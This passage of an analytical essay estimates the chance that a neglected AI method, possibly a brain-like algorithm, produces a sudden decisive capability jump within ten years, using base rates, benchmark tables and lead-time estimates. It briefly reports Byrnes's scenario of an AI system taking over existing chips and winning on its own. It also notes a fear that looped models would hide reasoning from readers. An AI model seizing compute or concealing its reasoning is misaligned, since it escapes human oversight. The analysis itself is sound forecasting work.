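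A result from October 2026 is closer to a neglected direction. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and engineers use it in devices such as phones and medical scanners. The standard method, from 1965, handles n measurements in about n log n steps. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI-generated algorithm published by OpenAI that needs very slightly fewer. In November the company proved that about n times the square root of log n operations are enough in the standard model, and that no algorithm in that model can do better. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, though the new method's hidden overheads could easily cancel the saving in practice.

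OpenAI's system also beat n log n for multiplying whole numbers, a bound that most experts believed was the best possible, according to the mathematician David Harvey. Few people spend years trying to beat a limit they believe is real. An AI system that tries anyway can find what the whole field has missed, and the same would have to happen with a neglected learning algorithm.

Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof will carry over to anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. Williams thinks this kind of ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

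Neglected AI methods can be hard to test. A computer can check a proof in full, and anyone can count the steps in an algorithm, but there is no such test for a new learning method whose small versions look useless.

Suppose AI agents try 10,000 dismissed ideas, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a great method. The chance that at least one is great is 86 percent. At $2,000 per idea, the search costs $20 million, which a frontier lab could easily afford. But suppose a $2,000 experiment reveals only one in 20 of the great methods, because the others show results only in larger tests. The chance that the search succeeds then falls to about 10 percent. Although agents make the search much cheaper, a method that works only at full size remains just as hard to recognise.

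Present models may not even make good use of cheap experiments. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. A researcher with these habits would be badly suited to finding a new paradigm and might discard one after finding it.

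Epoch's study and the mathematical results are compatible. The models did poorly when they had to judge what was interesting, and very well when someone gave them an exact goal and a reliable way to check whether they had reached it. For now, AI systems will probably search neglected directions well only when a person picks the direction and designs a good test. This could change quickly, since the Riemann proof came only six months after an OpenAI language model first solved even a fairly famous problem.

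If AI systems find the new method, they would more likely do so inside a frontier lab than outside one. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best models, can run far more copies than anyone else, and already produced the results in this section. The two labs' systems might also reach the same idea at about the same time. When OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems, in September, Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster were already working on a rival proof. They announced a stronger result in November.

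But the labs cannot keep this kind of search to themselves while they sell access to good models. A professor with an unusual theory of the cortex can now use AI agents to write the code and run the experiments, and Mirendil's single researcher trained a coding model that way. The professor would also have more reason than a frontier lab to look in that direction. If Byrnes is right about how few chips the method needs, a small group could still find it before the labs do, using models rented from them.

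## How likely such a jump is, and whether it would be decisive

In the average trend that AI Impacts studied, a large robust jump occurred about once every thousand years. At that rate, any one trend has about a 1 percent chance of such a jump in the next ten years (1 − 0.999¹⁰). This is the obvious starting point for a forecast about AI, but the true chance could easily be higher or lower.

The estimate may be too high because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to jump and found no large jumps in the six measures closest to a product's purpose. It also counts jumps from every source, including those that came from heavy spending on a familiar method.

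The per-year estimate may be too low because technology changed slowly in most of the years it covers. AI Impacts also counted jumps per new data point, and 1.4 percent of new points were large robust jumps. If AI systems set six new records a year on some measure, they would set 60 in ten years, and at 1.4 percent each there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one is a large jump. This figure is not reliable either, because records that come every two months usually bring small gains. But both calculations use the same history, and the second gives an answer more than 50 times the first.

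Nuño Sempere's rough figures for AI fall in between, at about 5.5 percent over ten years.

### A definition that suits AI

AI Impacts counted a jump as large if it was worth a century of earlier progress. Most AI benchmarks are only a few years old, so this standard makes little sense for them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against comparing all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

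OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how misleading a single new benchmark can be. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal. The table compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up that preserves hidden reasoning | No figure | 99.9% |
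| Artificial Analysis index | 61 | 61 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |

Astra's two ARC scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, and this change in the testing software raised its score by 37 points. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30.2 percent, so Astra's lead over the best earlier model was smaller than its lead over Sol.

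The same magazine reports that the two OpenAI models tied on the Artificial Analysis index, which covers knowledge, coding and reading. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra 4 points above Sol on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That index has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, so 4 points is about three months of progress.

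A sensible definition of a jump in AI is a one-year gain that puts a system at least two years ahead of the recent trend on a broad index like Epoch's. At the current rate, that means gaining about 45 points in a year instead of 15. No language model has clearly done this. The move to reasoning models put systems at most a year and a half ahead of the trend, and Claude Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead even at writing exploits, the skill that made it famous.

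The trend has to be recent because the index rose by only about 8 points a year before 2024. Someone using that older rate would expect a rise of 16 points in two years, see a rise of 30, and conclude that AI was almost two years ahead of schedule when it was following a newer, faster trend.

Epoch's index has weaknesses too. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. A gap of a point or two therefore means little. An AI system with a new ability that no benchmark tests might not stand out on the index.

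### Four things that have to happen

A neglected approach will produce a decisive jump in the next ten years only if the answer to all four questions in this table is yes. Each probability assumes that the answers above it were yes.

| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a much better paradigm within reach? | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Does it first work outside the well-funded directions? | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
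| Does it overtake language models suddenly? | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Chance of a jump** | **1.2%** | **4.5%** | **65%** |
| Does the lead last long enough to be decisive? | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Chance of a decisive jump** | **0.12%** | **0.9%** | **52%** |

The inputs are only illustrations, but there is some evidence for each. The high values roughly follow Byrnes's view that a brain-like method needs very few chips and very little research.

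Alexander's version of Lindy's law gives a starting estimate of how likely a better paradigm is. Over ten years, it implies a 53 percent chance of an advance as important as the Transformer and a 38 percent chance of one as important as modern deep learning.

Many experts also expect something new. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a 2025 report, and 76 percent of those who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the same researchers might be less sceptical now. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told students he bets there is a new architecture to be found that will be as big a gain as the Transformer was over the LSTM. But a new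 architecture could make language models better, as the Transformer did, without being a new paradigm.

Only a few past cases help predict where a new paradigm would first work. Of the four advances that did most to produce today's models, only deep learning came from poorly funded academics. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. By that rule, the chance that a new paradigm would come from a neglected source is (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 33 percent. Leaving out deep learning, because the AI industry hardly existed at the time, lowers this to 20 percent. Neolabs and AI research agents should lower it further, since both help unusual ideas get funding earlier. Byrnes would put the chance much higher, because he expects a brain-like method to look useless until late.

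Most new methods do not suddenly overtake old ones. Small disk drives caused no jump, and the turbojet caused a modest one. AlexNet and AlphaGo were several years early, but each did only one kind of task, so a broad index would have averaged their gains with results on other tasks. The industry's huge stock of chips makes a sudden rise more likely now.

Sudden success is also more likely if the method comes from outside the frontier labs. The most likely reason the labs missed it is that its early versions looked worthless, and such a method can go from useless to excellent quickly. Estimating each step separately and multiplying the results would miss this connection and give too low an answer, so 0.3 is a better guess than 0.2.

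### How long a lead would last

Leads in language models are short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the models that anyone can download trail the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's data and found a gap of six to seven months in computer security. The leading companies are even closer together. In October, Mantell and Stewart ranked OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first, with Google's best model level with Anthropic's second best.

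Benchmarks may make copying look quicker than it is. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests after just over four months. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that downloadable models became good enough for much serious coding only in the summer of 2026. On that view, R1 matched o1's scores about a year and a half before any downloadable model caught up in usefulness.

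A new paradigm would probably take longer to copy than a new kind of language model, because rivals have trained their engineers and written their software for the old paradigm. If copying the system takes them a year, its inventor will have spent that year improving it and will still be a year ahead when they finish. If the system also doubles the speed of its inventor's research, the lead will be two years' worth of ordinary progress, and if it makes research five times faster, the lead will be five years' worth. The size of the original jump may therefore matter less than how much the new system speeds up its own improvement.

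Secrecy could give the inventor more time, but large companies find it hard to keep secrets. In the week that OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the model might be a looped Transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times to do more computation without adding parameters. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes the fear that such models would do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. OpenAI had little time to benefit from any secrecy. Nine days after the report, a stockbroker wrote that the Chinese developer Zhipu had already made depth from looping a priority and run its first experiments, according to Yicai's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026).

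Zhipu could move quickly because the idea was already public. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reviews several papers on it. A small team could keep an idea secret for longer if nobody else was studying it, especially if the team never had to order thousands of chips.

A rich company can also buy an idea it missed, but it cannot stop the people who understand the idea from taking it to a rival. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google in 2021 after it refused to release his chatbot, and founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him and some of his team back. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that he left again less than two years later to lead OpenAI's research on architectures.

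Such purchases make an outsider less likely to take over the industry, but they do not make a decisive advance less likely overall. The inventor's bargaining position depends on how many chips the method needs. Someone who needs 5,000 might have to accept an offer, while someone who needs ten can refuse and keep working.

Turning a capable AI system into power may take longer than it takes rivals to copy the system. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will adapt much more slowly. Even if an AI system designed a drug in a day, the drug would still need years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that adoption trails invention by decades where safety is critical. Kapoor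 and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, rivals would have plenty of time to catch up while the leader was still looking for customers and waiting for permits.

This is a good argument about hospitals and banks, but some kinds of power can be gained faster. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, mostly from coding and similar work that needs no regulator's approval. A government could use a new system in its armed forces without waiting for a market, and someone willing to break the law could use it to attack computer networks.

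Byrnes expects the fastest route. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he suggests that there may already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems at human speed. If a system could take over those chips, it would not have to wait for companies to adopt it. In his scenario the system itself wins, not the company that built it, so it hardly matters how quickly rivals could copy the method. Copying it would take them months, and he thinks the system might win before then.

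A fair guess is that an inventor who has to earn money and obey the law has a 0.1 or 0.2 chance of gaining a lead that changes who holds power. The chance of dominating the industry should be higher, since a short lead in 2022 was enough to turn OpenAI from a small company into one of the two or three largest in AI. If dominating the industry counts as decisive and its chance is 0.4, the middle estimate for a decisive jump doubles to 1.8 percent.

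### Why the estimates differ so much

The high estimate of the probability of a decisive jump is 432 times the low one. The largest contribution, a factor of 8, comes from uncertainty about whether the lead would last. Whether the jump would be sudden contributes a factor of 4.5, where the method would first work contributes 4, and whether a better paradigm exists contributes 3.

These four disagreements are connected. If a brain-like method needs only a few chips and a few person-years, an outsider can afford to finish it, rivals get little warning, and the system may become powerful before anyone can copy it. Believing that the method needs so little therefore raises three of the inputs at once, and a forecast depends mostly on how likely that belief is to be true.

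The 52 percent estimate may be too high even for someone who fully agrees with Byrnes. In June 2025 he guessed that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. If every year in that range is equally likely, about a third of the probability falls before the end of 2036. Replacing the 0.9 in the table with one third lowers the chance of a decisive jump within ten years to about 19 percent.

The table below combines this figure with the middle estimate. For example, a reader who gives Byrnes's picture a 10 percent chance of being right would put the probability of a decisive jump at 0.1 × 19% + 0.9 × 0.9%, or 2.7 percent.

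| Chance that Byrnes's picture is right | Decisive jump, with his timing | Decisive jump, with the high inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 11.1% |

Byrnes's picture is probably wrong, but even a 10 percent chance that it is right accounts for most of the risk. Finding out whether he is right about computing power would therefore change the total risk estimate much more than improving the middle estimate would.

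A probability of 5 or 10 percent seems reasonable. The brain proves that a powerful learning algorithm exists and can run on little energy. But the estimate of person-years is a guess, Greenblatt has given good reasons to expect wasteful early versions, and language models have kept solving problems that Byrnes thought they might not be able to solve.

### What forecasters have said

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of this exact event, and the nearest forecasts cover much broader or much narrower ones. In the discussion after his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave about a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff, meaning a one-year doubling of the world economy with no four-year doubling before it. He gave 10 to 20 percent to the stranger kind of world Yudkowsky imagined.

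Christiano's 30 percent includes takeoffs driven by the best-funded methods, so it is weak evidence about neglected ones. It is also a forecast about the economy rather than AI, so language models could cause a fast takeoff while improving on trend. His 10 to 20 percent is closer to the event in question. Multiplying it by the middle guess of 0.3 for a neglected source gives 3 to 6 percent, which is close to the middle estimate of a jump, although Christiano did not limit his forecast to ten years.

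Christiano had meant the one-year doubling of world output to be more abrupt than anything in history. Another participant pointed out that, in one set of estimates, growth had twice sped up this sharply around the time agriculture began. Christiano accepted the correction but doubted the numbers, which are little more than guesses about ancient populations.

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the record on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. In late 2025, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) thought this 98 percent likely, up from 90 percent in an earlier Metaculus forecast. Traders using play money on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* put it at 64 percent in April 2026.

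Part of that gap may come from the wording. One Manifold trader asked Rush whether a mixture of experts (a model that sends each token to a few of many smaller networks) counts, and Rush reportedly said yes, as long as the experts are Transformers. It is less clear whether hybrids of a Transformer and another design count. Traders also have little reason to tie up play money for months to win a small amount on a near certainty.

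With less than a month to go, the Transformer looks almost certain to win the bet. Even if Astra loops its layers, it would presumably still be Transformer-like. But the result should barely change anyone's forecast of a jump. The bet is about a network's design, so a slightly better hybrid could have won it for the other side without changing how models learn. It also covers only the past few years, and a neglected method might hold no records until shortly before it became important.

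A more useful, longer-term question is Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, where traders put the probability of yes at 51 percent. The market is small and uses no real money, but it suggests that people who expect Transformers to win this year's bet can still doubt that the first AGI will be one. It also fits a middle guess of 0.5 that a better paradigm is within reach.

### Signs that should change the estimate

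Some of these signs would make a decisive jump more likely overall, while others would mainly change who was likely to make it.

| Sign | What it would change |
|---|---|
| A new method gains more than language models do from each tenfold increase in computing power, across several sizes | A better paradigm is more likely to be within reach |
| A simulation based on a theory of the cortex does something useful | The same, and Byrnes's picture becomes much more likely |
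| Several researchers in a small field stop publishing at about the same time | A sudden advance and a long lead both become more likely |
| Frontier labs begin large training runs of unusual methods | An outsider is less likely to be first, but a jump could be larger |
| Language models stop improving while spending continues to rise | A better paradigm becomes more valuable, and more labs look for one |
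| Downloadable models fall a year or more behind the best ones | Leads last longer |

Suppose a reader gives Byrnes's picture a 10 percent chance of being right, and then a cortex simulation learns to do something useful on a single graphics card. If that result is five times as likely when he is right as when he is wrong, the odds that he is right rise from 1:9 to 5:9, which raises the probability from 10 percent to about 36 percent. With his timing, the chance of a decisive jump rises from 2.7 percent to about 7 percent.

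Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers begin to accept such papers, a new paradigm will probably come sooner, but it is more likely to come from a frontier lab.

Small teams of outsiders can clearly still make large gains on a hard test. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of an annual contest on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of visual puzzles, scored 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. Faisal attributes the year's progress partly to symbolic reasoning, which investors rarely fund by itself. But the organisers offered prizes for improving this particular score, and the winners had to publish their code, so nobody gained a lasting lead. The result would be much stronger evidence for such a jump if the same methods also did well at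 ordinary office work.

Some of these signs would also appear earlier than others. A stall in language models would be obvious within a year, and Raschka's measure would show a growing lead within months. If a team needed just ten chips and no investors, outsiders might notice only that it had stopped publishing papers.
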